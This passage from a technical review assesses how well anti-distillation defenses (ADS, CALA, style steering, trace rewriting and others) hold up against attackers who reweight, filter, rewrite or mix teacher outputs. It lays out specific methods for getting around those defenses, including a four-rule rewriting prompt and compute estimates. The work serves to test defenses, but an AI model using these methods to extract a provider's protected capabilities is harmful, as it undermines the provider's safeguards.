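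$$p_{\text{effective}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\beta - \lambda)\, v(x, y)}.$$

If both sides used the same value scores and $\beta$ equaled $\lambda$, the student would train on the equivalent of undefended text. A real attacker can't cancel the defense exactly, because it has one trace per prompt and can't give weight to a good trace that the teacher never wrote. Some of the scores from the provider's proxy will also differ from those of the attacker's student.

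The main drawback is the need for trusted examples. Allouah and colleagues split GSM8K into 5,238 training prompts, 2,246 held-out prompts and 1,319 final test prompts, and MATH into 5,000, 2,500 and 5,000. An attacker with more than 2,000 trusted worked solutions could also train on them directly. To measure what the defended teacher adds for such an attacker, a tester should train one student on the held-out examples alone and use its score as the baseline.

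### How much protection is left

The table shows results averaged over three runs. The last two columns, derived from the reported scores, show how much the defense lowered the student's score compared with undefended text under the same weighting.

| Test | Defense | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Points lost, passive | Points lost, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
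| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | – | – |
| GSM8K | ADS, λ = 0.052 | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 22.9 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | PoE, γ = 0.65 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 18.0 | 7.3 |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | – | – |
| MATH | ADS, λ = 0.08 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| MATH | PoE, γ = 0.75 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

On GSM8K, ADS appears to lower a passive attacker's score by 22.9 points, from 57.2% to 34.3%. It lowers the adaptive attacker's score by 5.2 points, from 56.7% to 51.5%. The passive attacker therefore keeps 59% of the gain over the undistilled score of 0.76%, while the adaptive attacker keeps 91%. For PoE, the shares are 68% and 87%.

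The remaining 5.2-point loss in the student's accuracy comes with a 5.1-point loss in the teacher's. Libon and colleagues found the same one-to-one ratio after GPT-4o mini had deleted the noise, although the treatments have little in common. This is still a better result for the provider than raising the temperature. But ADS was supposed to reduce the student's accuracy much more than the teacher's, and most of that difference seems to come from damage that an attacker can remove or avoid.

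With passive students, ADS looks stronger than PoE on GSM8K. With adaptive students, PoE is 2 points ahead, but the standard errors are 1.5 points for ADS and 1.2 for PoE, so three runs are too few to show which is better. The MATH results are even less certain. ADS lowered the adaptive student's score there by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, which is compatible with no protection. Allouah and colleagues describe the adaptive student's improvement under ADS as about 50% on both tests, a relative gain that corresponds to 17 points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MATH.

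### Why dropping traces and trimming them give different results

Allouah and colleagues also tested simple filtering, which discards whole traces and trains on the rest. With ADS at λ = 0.055, filtering raised the student's GSM8K score by 2.6 points, from 32.7% to 35.3%, while reweighting raised it to 51.0%. With PoE, filtering raised the score by 5.5 points. The ADS result seems to conflict with that of Libon and colleagues, who used a simple script to recover much of the performance lost to ADS.

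A third test helps explain the difference. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* introduces a defense called CALA, which adds a small trained module to the teacher. The module shifts probability among tokens that are already likely, so the text stays more fluent than under ADS. The paper's attacker discarded the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity, then trained a Llama-3.2-3B student on the rest. All scores are for GSM8K.

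| Teacher accuracy, approximate (%) | ADS, all traces (%) | ADS, filtered (%) | CALA, all traces (%) | CALA, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| 84 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| 79 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| 65 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 34.2 | 44.6 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a change of a point or two means little. Filtering did almost nothing against ADS, except perhaps at the strongest setting. Against CALA, it helped more as the defense got stronger, with a gain of 10.4 points at the strongest setting.

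Filtering works poorly against ADS partly because a filter must keep or discard a whole trace. Discarding Larry's trace removes a correct solution along with the column of "xD", and keeping it means the student trains on both. Since ADS leaves some noise in a large share of its traces, discarding a fifth of them leaves most of the noise and gives the student fewer problems to learn from. Repetition deletion removes the loop but keeps the solution.

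Perplexity is also a poor way to find loops. The hundredth copy of a word is easy to predict, so a trace with a short solution and a long loop can have a lower average perplexity than a good trace. The filter may therefore have kept some of the worst ADS traces. CALA's damage may be concentrated in fewer traces and easier to detect by perplexity, but the paper doesn't test this.

Reweighting also works on whole traces, but it recovered far more than filtering did, so the choice of traces matters as well as whether to drop or trim them. Allouah and colleagues show a low-scoring trace that repeats the word "raiding" over and over after one sensible sentence. A high-scoring trace opens with the stray letters "DIEC" but then solves its problem and checks the result. The value score measures a trace's effect on the student, so a trace with a few stray letters can still score higher than one that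 loops.

The studies also used different settings, so their gains in points can't be compared directly. The undistilled student scored above 20% for Libon and colleagues but below 1% for Allouah and colleagues, so beating that baseline means much less in the second study, where it is almost automatic. On GSM8K, λ ranges from 0.0553 to 0.107 in the first study and from 0.043 to 0.060 in the second, so the two overlap only at the weak end of the first study's range. Their students also trained for different numbers of epochs.

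The results don't really contradict each other, then, but they don't show which treatment is best. A tester could compare the treatments by storing one set of ADS traces and training students on five versions of it: untreated, filtered, trimmed, reweighted, and trimmed before reweighting. Using three seeds and repeating the treatments on undefended text would take 30 training runs, with no further calls to the teacher. The last combination deserves the most attention because trimming would recover solutions that reweighting alone discards.

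### When nobody can check the answers

GSM8K and most other tests in this field come with an answer key, but many of the tasks that attackers care about do not. The treatments differ in how much they depend on an answer key.

| Treatment | What the attacker needs | Extra calls | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition deletion | The text alone | None | The damage involves no repetition, or good text repeats itself |
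| Discarding wrong answers | Known answers | None | The defense keeps the answers correct |
| Asking again | Known answers | One or more for each failure | The defense keeps the answers correct, or calls are scarce |
| Reweighting | Trusted worked examples and the student's gradients | None | The attacker has no clean examples of the task |

Repetition deletion works without a key, but its rules suit short mathematics problems. Applied literally, they would turn 1000000 into 10 and "3 + 3 + 3 = 9" into "3 + 3 = 9". They would also reduce eight spaces of indentation to one, which can break a Python program. Such errors evidently did little harm on GSM8K, but an attacker who wants code would have to write rules that delete less. The script also has little to delete under defenses that rarely cause loops, such as style steering. A tester should therefore read a sample of the defended text before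 choosing a cleaning method, as an attacker would.

Treatments that rely on correct answers can miss damaged traces even when an answer key exists. Trace rewriting and TARS damage the reasoning but try to leave the final answer intact, so a damaged trace passes the check as easily as a good one. ADS sometimes has the same effect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* calls it anti-distillation hacking when the teacher reaches the right answer but its reasoning is incoherent. Asking again until the answer is right would not remove such traces.

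Without an answer key, the attacker needs another way to judge replies. For code, it can run tests. For questions with short answers, it can ask several times and keep a reply that agrees with the majority, though this uses up calls and fails if the defense pushes the teacher toward the same mistake each time. For a legal memo or a business plan, no two replies will match, so the attacker would need a person or another model to grade them. A grader that rewards fluent writing could easily pass text from a defense such as CALA, which is designed to stay fluent. The CALA paper lists attacks that use a verifier (a program or model that checks each reply) as untested. The matched-utility budget also can't be applied to open-ended tasks like these, because there is no clear point at which a reply becomes correct and the attempts can be counted.

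Reweighting is better suited to these tasks because it doesn't require the attacker to judge individual replies. An attacker with a few hundred memos by good lawyers could use them as the trusted examples. The scores would be noisier than with 2,246 mathematics problems, and they would be higher for traces that resemble those memos, including in style. The examples must also come from a source other than the defended teacher, because if they contain the same damage as the traces, the value score will rate damaged traces as useful.

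The extra computation grows with the student's size, since the program needs gradient information for every trace at every step. For a student with hundreds of billions of weights, an attacker might compute the scores on a small model and reuse them for the large one. The attacker would then rely on a proxy, as the provider does with ADS, and the scores might not carry over to the large model.

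## Paraphrasing and rewriting the teacher's outputs

Filters and cleaning scripts can only delete a teacher's words, but an attacker can also use another model, the rewriter, to rewrite every reply before the student trains on it. This turns paraphrasing, which Jiang tested as a defense, into an attack. The more freely the rewriter can change the text, the more damage it can repair, but the harder it is to tell whether the student is learning from the teacher or from the rewriter.

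### What three kinds of rewriter can remove

The published attacks on trace rewriting and style steering used three rewriters. Parrot paraphrases one sentence at a time. DIPPER works on whole paragraphs, so it can replace words in context and reorder sentences. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a general language model, so the attacker can tell it what to keep and drop. The table lists what each rewriter should be able to repair, based on how it works. Nobody has measured these abilities separately.

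| Damage in the text | Parrot | DIPPER | Instructed language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word choice | Often | Often | Yes |
| Stray tokens | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Digressions | No | No | Yes, if it can tell what is relevant |
| False starts | No | No | Yes, if the text retracts them or the model spots the mistake |
| Wrong or missing steps | No | No | Only by working them out itself |

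The attacker could also ask the teacher for plain text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried this with an instruction that forbade technical jargon and demanded elementary-school English. The instruction worked when the jargon came from an ordinary written instruction to the teacher, but it had no effect when the jargon came from steering the model's activations. In one published reply, the steered teacher still called what seems to be a wallet a "cutaneous repository". The attacker therefore needs a separate rewriter against style steering.

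### Two paraphrasers that did not help

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tested Parrot on traces from its strongest defense, the optimized rewriting instruction. The attacker paraphrased the traces and fine-tuned students on them in the usual way. On GSM8K, the three main students scored below 14% with the defense alone, and paraphrasing lowered their accuracy further. The paper attributes this to paraphrasing destroying even more of the structure of the reasoning.

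This result doesn't show that the defense resists rewriting in general. Most of the defended GSM8K traces that Allouah and colleagues examined contained only a few words, so a paraphraser had almost no reasoning to restore and could easily garble the answer. A second experiment in the same paper suggests that Parrot itself damages mathematical text. To test a watermark, the researchers hid a short message in 10% of the traces and told the rewriting model to leave the logical steps and the answer unchanged. When the attacker ran Parrot on this nearly undamaged text, students also lost accuracy.

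Ngo and Chattopadhyay used DIPPER to paraphrase GSM8K traces written in an even mix of their four styles, and the students' accuracy stayed low. They conclude that surface paraphrasing can't remove changes to a trace's structure, which is plausible, since rewording a digression doesn't remove it. But they didn't run DIPPER on undefended traces to measure the harm it does by itself. It may have removed some of the defense's damage while adding its own, for example by moving a calculation ahead of the numbers it needs.

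A failed paraphrasing attack is weak evidence for a defense unless students can still learn from undefended traces rewritten by the same paraphraser. If paraphrasing undefended traces lowers student scores by 20 points, the tester should choose a better paraphraser before drawing any conclusion about the defense.

### A language model that normalizes the style

The stronger attack in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's paper gives each trace to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with four rules:

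1. Keep every fact, calculation and final answer exactly as given, without recomputing anything.
2. Remove anything irrelevant to reaching the answer.
3. Write plainly and consistently, like a single careful tutor.
4. Keep the order of the steps, without merging or splitting them.

The instruction doesn't mention any of the four defensive styles, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether or how the provider altered the text.

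Students learned easily from the rewritten traces on both GSM8K and MATH. Traces in the distractor, dead-end and jargon styles, which the provider had chosen to be confusing, made better training data after the rewrite than before. Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to the length of these replies, which lets the rewriter clean up the reasoning and still keep plenty of detail. Scratchpad replies are shorter and contain less material for the rewriter to use.

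There are at least two other possible explanations. One is consistency, because the third rule gives every trace the same voice. Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite Lippmann and Yang, who found that students can learn more from a uniformly written dataset than from a stronger model's original reasoning. The other is that the rewriter improved the solutions. The paper compares the rewritten traces with undefended traces that were left unchanged. Rewriting the undefended traces with the same four rules would help separate the defense's effect from the rewriter's.

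Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that a capable rewriter can substantially undermine their defense. They still see it as a cheap deterrent, because the attacker has to pay for the rewriting and may discover the damage only after training a student. Their timings suggest that this extra cost is modest and might discourage a hobbyist but not a large AI company. Their 12B teacher wrote 7,473 steered GSM8K answers in about 2 hours and 7 minutes on one graphics card, or roughly one answer per second. At the same speed, a 14B rewriter would need about 190 days on one card to rewrite 16 million replies, the number of exchanges Anthropic reported. On 1,000 cards, the job would take less than five hours, or about two days if the replies were ten times as long.

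### The argument from preserved content

The success of normalization fits a general argument against many defenses. A defended reply has to stay correct and complete, or it will serve customers worse. A capable model can plainly restate any reply that a capable reader can follow. If students learn well from these restatements, the defense only adds a rewriting step for the attacker.

Javaheri and colleagues similarly expect that any reply with the same meaning as the original lets an attacker approximately rebuild the original, and that this gets easier the more information the reply contains. The rebuilt trace doesn't have to match exactly, because later reinforcement learning can make the student more reliable. They also point out that paraphrasing often breaks watermarks that rely on subtle text patterns.

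If the argument is right, a defense can still work after a good rewriter paraphrases the teacher's outputs only if it removes content or makes some of it false. Style steering mostly does neither, and it failed, which is consistent with the argument. Other defenses are harder to classify.

Some traces defended with ADS or CALA contain false reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* reports a blinded audit of 100 GSM8K traces from teachers with about the same accuracy. The reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of 50 CALA traces and 31 of 50 ADS traces. The audit covers only defended traces, so the teacher might have made some of these errors without the defense. A rewriter that follows the rule against recomputing would preserve the errors.

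In one trace from style steering, a strongly steered teacher had to calculate the pay for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. It rounded 50/60 to 0.83 and answered $9.96 instead of $10. A faithful rewriter has to keep the $9.96. Changing it to $10 would produce better training data, but the rewriter would then have solved part of the problem itself.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed Skeleton-Guided Reasoning Editing (SGRE) in *Answer-then-Edit*. The method is meant to remove content from the teacher's output. The teacher first solves the problem normally. A small model then reduces the solution to a skeleton, which is a list of brief claims and the dependencies between them. A program merges neighboring claims into blocks, and the teacher is told to turn the blocks back into dense, formal prose without intermediate calculations. The final answer stays the same. The experiments added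 these stages one at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

| Student and test | Ordinary traces (%) | Skeleton only (%) | Skeleton as dense prose (%) | Full SGRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 66.3 | 44.3 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.2 | 48.3 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.7 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.3 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

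On GSM8K, cutting the solution down to a skeleton lowered the Llama student's score by 22 points, and the later stages lowered it by another 25. If the later stages changed only the presentation, a good rewriter should bring the score back up to about 44%. The figure could be lower, because the dense prose also hides numbers, or higher, because the rewriter may fill in missing steps. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't test a rewriting attack.

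The published examples also raise doubts about how much SGRE removes. In a problem about the paws of 12 dogs, the skeleton keeps every calculation, and the final prose is a complete solution in plain English. The teacher seems to have ignored the instruction to be obscure. Because a defense's description may be misleading, a tester should read the defended text before deciding whether the defense removes content.

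Rewriting should help an attacker much more against TARS, which deletes sentences, when it deletes only a few. Hartman and colleagues target planning and self-checking sentences because these add few facts or calculations, so a rewriter could probably guess many of them from the remaining steps. On GSM8K, deleting up to five sentences lowered the average quality rating only from 4.89 to 4.68 out of 5. Deleting up to fifteen lowered it to 1.73, which suggests that most of the solution was gone. The robustness tests of TARS covered only repeated queries and filtering, not rewriting.

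A similar prediction follows for trace rewriting. A rewriter should recover little from GSM8K traces a few words long. On MATH, a language model rated the coherence of the defended traces at 3.90 out of 5, almost the same as the original 3.97, so much of the reasoning may remain. The defense lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH score by about 30 points, which leaves plenty of room for a recovery. Parrot is too weak to test this prediction. CALA's robustness to paraphrasing is also untested, and Allouah and colleagues did not let PoE's attacker rewrite its traces.

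Removing content does not guarantee protection either, because a rewriter that can solve the problem can supply every missing step. Removal protects the provider only on problems the rewriter can't solve, though these are also the problems on which an attacker most needs the teacher. Grade-school mathematics is a poor test of this protection because many downloadable models already solve most of it.

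### When the rewriter is the real teacher

The normalization test has this weakness. Its 14B rewriter was larger than the teacher, Gemma 3 12B. Javaheri and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model half the rewriter's size, scored 82.3% on GSM8K before any further training. The rewriter could probably have solved most of the problems without the teacher's traces. An attacker who already had that rewriter would have little reason to distill Gemma 3 12B for mathematics.

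Rewriters add their own knowledge even when they aren't asked to. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the provider's 120B rewriter raised the 7B teacher's accuracy by about 22% on MATH and by as much as 34.7% on MMLU-Pro. With a 20B rewriter, the teacher's GSM8K accuracy rose by only half a point. Some of the gain on MATH may come from finishing solutions that the 2,048-token limit had cut off, but even then the rewriter was solving problems as well as rewording the traces. It was given only the trace, so withholding the question doesn't stop a rewriter from adding its own knowledge.

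Some attacks depend almost entirely on the helper model. In one setting of *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), a helper model trained on a different teacher's traces writes the reasoning from only the question and the target's final answer. The student may then learn mostly from that other teacher.

The remedy is a rewriter-only control, a student trained on the rewriter's own solutions to the same questions. The rewriter should use the same plain style but never see the defended teacher's text. The tester also has to rewrite the undefended traces. With $L$ for a student's score, the share of the gain that the attacker retains becomes

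$$G = \frac{L(\text{rewritten defended text}) - L(\text{rewriter's own solutions})}{L(\text{rewritten undefended text}) - L(\text{rewriter's own solutions})}.$$

The invented figures below show why the control matters. An attacker tries two rewriters on the same defended text.

| Student trained on (all figures invented) | Weak rewriter | Strong rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Defended text as it came | 50% | 50% |
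| Rewriter's own solutions | 48% | 67% |
| Rewritten defended text | 64% | 68% |
| Rewritten undefended text | 68% | 70% |

The strong rewriter produces the better student, but its own solutions already bring the student to 67%, and the defended text adds only one point. A tester without the control would miss this and conclude that the strong rewriter had done more to break the defense. With the weak rewriter, the defended text adds 16 of a possible 20 points, so $G$ is 0.8 and the defense has largely failed. For the strong rewriter, $G$ is 1/3, but the differences are too small for that figure to mean much. The tester would need harder problems, on which the teacher is clearly better than the rewriter.

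Neither the Parrot test nor the two tests by Ngo and Chattopadhyay report this control. It matters less for Parrot and DIPPER, which don't solve mathematics problems, than for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The closest design is a comparison by Lee and colleagues that *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses as a baseline. In it, a model writes one set of reasoning from the question alone and another while also seeing the correct answer or a reference program. Both sets cover the same problems, go through the same correctness filter and train students in the same way. A tester could add a third set, for which the model also sees the defended trace. Comparing the three sets would show how much the answer helps the attacker and how much the teacher's reasoning adds.

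A tester can also limit what the rewriter contributes. Libon and colleagues had the student itself rephrase ADS traces, or let GPT-4o mini only delete tokens. A student has little knowledge to add to its own training data, and a model that can only delete can't supply a missing step, although it can still use its knowledge to choose what to delete. The accuracy these students recovered is therefore stronger evidence that the defended text still contained the useful content.

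### Reporting the rewriter's size and cost

A rewriting attack that works with a 3B model is a more serious threat than one that needs a model as good as the teacher. The tester should try at least two rewriters. One should be no more capable than the student, and the other should be the strongest that a realistic attacker would own. For each, the report should give:

- **The model:** its name, version and size, and its own score on the test questions next to the teacher's and the student's.
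- **The instruction:** the full wording, and whether the rewriter sees the question, the correct answer or examples of undefended text.
- **The changes:** the length of the traces before and after, and the share of final answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
- **The cost:** the number of tokens the rewriter read and wrote, and the computing time or price, next to the cost of collecting the traces and training the student.

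The tester should count the answers that the rewriter corrects separately from those it makes wrong, because the two can cancel out. If a rewriter corrects 100 wrong answers and makes 100 correct ones wrong, the accuracy of the training data stays the same, even though the rewriter has added its own knowledge. The counts also don't include reasoning errors that leave the final answer unchanged, so the tester should compare a sample of traces line by line and note every calculation that the rewriter added, dropped or altered.

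## Mixing several teachers and undefended data

An attacker can try to repair the defended text by rewriting it, or can leave it unchanged and add enough good text from other sources that the damage matters less. Published tests rarely account for the second approach.

### Where the other data comes from

The US agencies list models from four American developers among Moonshot AI's teachers, and open research also combines teachers. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) describes a standard pipeline in which several teachers each write a full solution to a problem, a program scores the solutions, and the student trains on the best one. In another pipeline, GPT-5 mini merges the teachers' solutions into one trace. The paper's own method builds each trace step by step from several candidate continuations, so one trace could contain both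 defended and undefended text.

The method in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) compares the teachers' outputs by meaning and filters out the outliers. An attacker who used it might discard many damaged traces without suspecting a defense.

Some useful data doesn't come from a commercial teacher. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) turns human experts' solutions into training traces without a larger model. The student generates much of each trace, and a version of the same model with access to the expert's solution fills in only where necessary.

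Hartman and colleagues leave clean data out of their formal model of the problem because a provider will not supply clean traces. That assumption is reasonable for the provider running the defense, but the attacker can still get clean text from other providers, downloadable models and people.

### The defended fraction

Let $f$ be the share of training examples that a defense has altered. It depends on the share $s$ of examples that come from the defended teacher and the share $r$ of that teacher's replies that the defense altered:

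$$f = s \cdot r.$$

Most published tests set both to 1. In practice, $r$ is lower for a defense such as style steering if its detector misses some of the attacker's requests. If the detector flags 80% of the attacker's requests and the teacher supplies half of the data, $f$ is 40%.

The share of examples that are defended can differ from the share of text that is defended, because defenses also change the length of replies. The table shows how much of the text would be defended if half of the replies were defended. The first three rows use average lengths that Ngo and Chattopadhyay measured on 20 GSM8K questions. The last row uses the median lengths that Allouah and colleagues found in the rewritten GSM8K traces.

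| Defense | Undefended length | Defended length | Defended share of the text when $f$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe | 247 tokens | 1,465 tokens | 86% |
| ADS | 247 tokens | 512 tokens | 67% |
| Style steering | 247 tokens | 314 tokens | 56% |
| Trace rewriting | 240 words | 2 words | about 1% |

If training averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, long replies influence the student more than short ones. Short replies can still do more harm than their length suggests. For example, a student trained on bare answers to half of its problems may learn to skip the reasoning, even though those answers make up only 1% of the text. A tester should therefore report $f$ both by examples and by tokens.

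### A test with partly defended data

The closest direct evidence comes from style steering. Ngo and Chattopadhyay studied what happens when the detector misses some of the attacker's requests by steering 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training responses and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini on each set and tested them on GSM8K and MATH-500.

Both students did about as well with up to 50% of the responses steered as with none. The harm became clear only at 75% and was greater for Phi-4-mini, the smaller student. Ngo and Chattopadhyay conclude that the defense needs a detector that catches most of an attacker's requests. Jiang's poisoning test is consistent with this, since up to 30% wrong answers had little effect, but undefended text did not improve Jiang's student on mathematics either.

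The result doesn't establish a sharp threshold between 50% and 75%. Qwen3-8B lost about 6% to 7% with every response steered. If the loss grew in proportion to $f$, it would be about 3% with half the responses steered, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a 500-question test. The case for a threshold is stronger for Phi-4-mini, which lost around 10% with full steering and would have lost about 5% with half steered if its loss were also proportional.

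A threshold may exist because the defense splits its responses among four styles. If this test used the same even mix as the main experiment, half of the data at $f$ = 50% was plain and each defensive style made up 12.5%. At 75%, the plain style made up 25% and each defensive style nearly 19%. The students always output their most likely token, so they may have kept to the plain style as long as it was clearly the most common. A defense with only one style might therefore start to do harm at a lower $f$.

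Another possibility is that half of the clean data was enough. Ngo and Chattopadhyay kept the size of the training set fixed, so at $f$ = 50% on GSM8K the student still had more than 3,700 ordinary solutions. It may have learned nearly everything it could from those and nothing from the rest. Training a student on the clean half alone would have tested this, but they did not do so.

### Two teachers, one of them defended

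If an attacker takes equal numbers of replies from two teachers and only one has a defense, $f$ is at most 50%. If the style-steering result carries over, the defense would do little or no visible harm. With four equal teachers, three would have to defend every reply for $f$ to reach 75%. A provider defending alone would reach 75% only if it supplied at least three-quarters of the attacker's data.

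This is only an inference. In the style-steering test, the clean responses came from the same teacher as the steered ones, so they reflected the same underlying ability and much the same habits. A second teacher may be weaker, which would make the clean half less useful, or it may be better at the problems where the defended teacher does badly. Its normal style will also differ, and nobody has measured whether a student learns as well from two ordinary styles plus a defensive one.

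The result also may not hold for defenses that damage the text more. The steered half still contains mostly correct solutions, and the student can learn something from them, while strong ADS or trace rewriting may leave little to learn from.

### How interchangeable commercial teachers are

The value of the clean half depends on how well another teacher can replace the defended one. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's scores with each teacher in Allouah and colleagues' test of commercial models, and how much each teacher's traces added beyond questions and final answers alone (3.43% on GSM8K and 11.25% on MATH).

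| Teacher | GSM8K (%) | Added by the traces, points | MATH (%) | Added by the traces, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 48.3 | 12.09 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 50.1 | 16.33 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 51.4 | 14.83 | 3.6 |

The three teachers helped the student about equally on GSM8K, where the worst produced 94% of the best one's gain. On MATH, Claude's traces produced about six times the gain of Gemini's. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because other MATH scores in the same paper have standard errors of up to nearly 3 points over three runs.

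These scores show the most that one provider can achieve alone. If OpenAI made the text of GPT-5.4 mini completely useless for training, an attacker who wanted the best single teacher for GSM8K would switch to Claude and lose 1.2 points. On MATH, a perfect defense of Claude would lower such an attacker's score by 1.5 points, the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 mini. If either of the other two providers defended its model instead, the attacker would lose nothing. An attacker can always leave out the defended text, so no defense can push the attacker's score below what the undefended sources provide.

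Whether defending alone is worthwhile therefore depends on the provider's goal. If a provider only wants to stop attackers from using its own service, a good defense may do that by sending them to a competitor. If it wants to keep a rival from acquiring a capability, the other providers of that capability have to defend their models too. When only one provider defends, any damage to replies also falls entirely on that provider and its customers, while the attacker may lose only a point or two.

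The argument is weaker where one model is clearly ahead. Teachers look alike on grade-school mathematics because all of them can solve most of it. MiniMax quickly switched to a new Claude model, which suggests that it did not consider the available teachers equivalent. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, compared several candidate teachers before building its dataset. The two stronger teachers each raised the student's average score by at least 4.5 points over the baseline, and the project kept the better one. Until a competitor catches up, a provider with a unique lead in some skill has more to protect and a better chance of protecting it alone.

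### What other mixture tests measured

No published study appears to have tested a text defense by training a student on defended replies from one teacher mixed with undefended replies from another. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), which introduced PART, compares students trained on original traces with students trained on rewritten ones. The multi-teacher methods described above are for training better students, not for testing defenses.

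*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) has a similar design but measures how well distillation can be detected. It adapts the mathematics of ADS to leave a statistical mark that a student will pick up and the provider can later detect. The researchers varied the marked share of the GSM8K training data from 0 to 100%, taking the unmarked remainder from the same teacher. The mark became harder to detect as the marked share fell. The paper does not report how well students solved problems at each share.

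*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) found that mixing data from more watermarked sources made the watermarks harder to detect without hurting the student. However, every source was the same model with a different watermark.

Other marks survive heavy dilution. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), all four models tested still carried a detectable watermark when marked text made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) had a teacher end its replies to 582 of 3,009 training prompts (about 19%) with a follow-up question, and the students reliably learned to do the same.

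These results don't imply that a defense against learning would survive the same dilution. A detector can combine weak evidence from thousands of tokens, so it can pick up a slight bias in the student's word choice. A bias that slight seldom makes the student get problems wrong, which is what a defense has to do.

Clean data may not always rescue the student, as two results from other settings show. *RAPID* (2026), a defense for image generators, mixed protected images with clean ones from other sources and reported harm even when the protected share was low, although the harm grew with the share. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) altered the teacher's token probabilities rather than its text. Its students also trained on correct reference answers, but in some cases they did worse than students trained on those answers alone. Those students received the clean and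 defended signals at the same time, whereas in a mixture of teachers the signals usually come from different examples, which the attacker can separate.

### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a defended teacher (A), an undefended teacher (B), and a student related to neither. For example, A could be DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, B Gemma 3 12B, and the student Llama-3.2-3B. The teachers can swap roles to test style steering, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay built for Gemma. The tester should first train a student on each teacher's undefended text alone to check that the teachers are comparable, because mixing in a much weaker second teacher provides little evidence about mixing interchangeable teachers.

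The amount of clean data has to stay the same while the amount of defended data changes. If the total stays fixed, raising $f$ from 25% to 75% also removes two-thirds of the clean examples, and a drop in the score could come from either change. But adding defended examples makes the training set larger, which may help by itself. Each mixture therefore needs a control that adds the same number of undefended replies from A to the same prompts. The sizes below fit within GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, with a different problem for every example.

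| Training set | Clean replies from B | Replies added from A | Defended fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 1,800 | None | 0% |
| Defended mixtures | 1,800 | 600, 1,800 or 5,400, defended | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| Undefended controls | 1,800 | 600, 1,800 or 5,400, undefended | 0% |

With three random seeds, these seven training sets require 21 runs. Repeating them with undefended text from A in place of B's text would require another 21 and show whether text from a second teacher has a different effect from undefended text from the same teacher.

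Because defenses change the length of replies, the tester should also match the sets by number of tokens. In *TextSeal* (2026), a quality filter kept different numbers of traces for different watermarks, so the researchers compared the students again, first with equal numbers of traces and then with equal numbers of tokens.

For each amount of added text, the share of the available gain that survives the defense is

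$$G = \frac{L(\text{B + defended A}) - L(\text{B alone})}{L(\text{B + undefended A}) - L(\text{B alone})}.$$

Suppose the student scores 60% with B alone and 68% after the tester adds undefended replies from A. If adding defended replies instead gives 66%, the attacker keeps three-quarters of the gain. If it gives 60%, the defense has made A's text worthless to this attacker. A score of 55% would be no better for the provider, because an attacker who checks the student on a few held-out problems would drop A's text and return to 60%.

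Like the earlier versions of $G$, this one means little if the undefended gain is near zero. The tester can then use fewer than 1,800 clean examples or choose harder problems on which A is better than B. But if A's text adds nothing at any realistic amount of clean data, there is no gain on that task for the defense to prevent.

Two variations would bring the test closer to a real campaign. In one, both teachers answer the same problems, so the student sees a clean solution to every problem that also has a damaged one. In the other, both teachers use defenses, first the same one and then two different ones. This raises $f$ to 100% and would show whether providers get protection when they all defend their models that one provider can't get alone.

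## Changing how the student is trained

An attacker can also train the same student on the same text differently, by changing the fine-tuning settings or adding another training stage afterwards. Researchers have barely tested defenses against other fine-tuning settings. In one paper, Javaheri and colleagues test the effect of reinforcement learning after distillation, and their results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

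### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the student. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the student then uses

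$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

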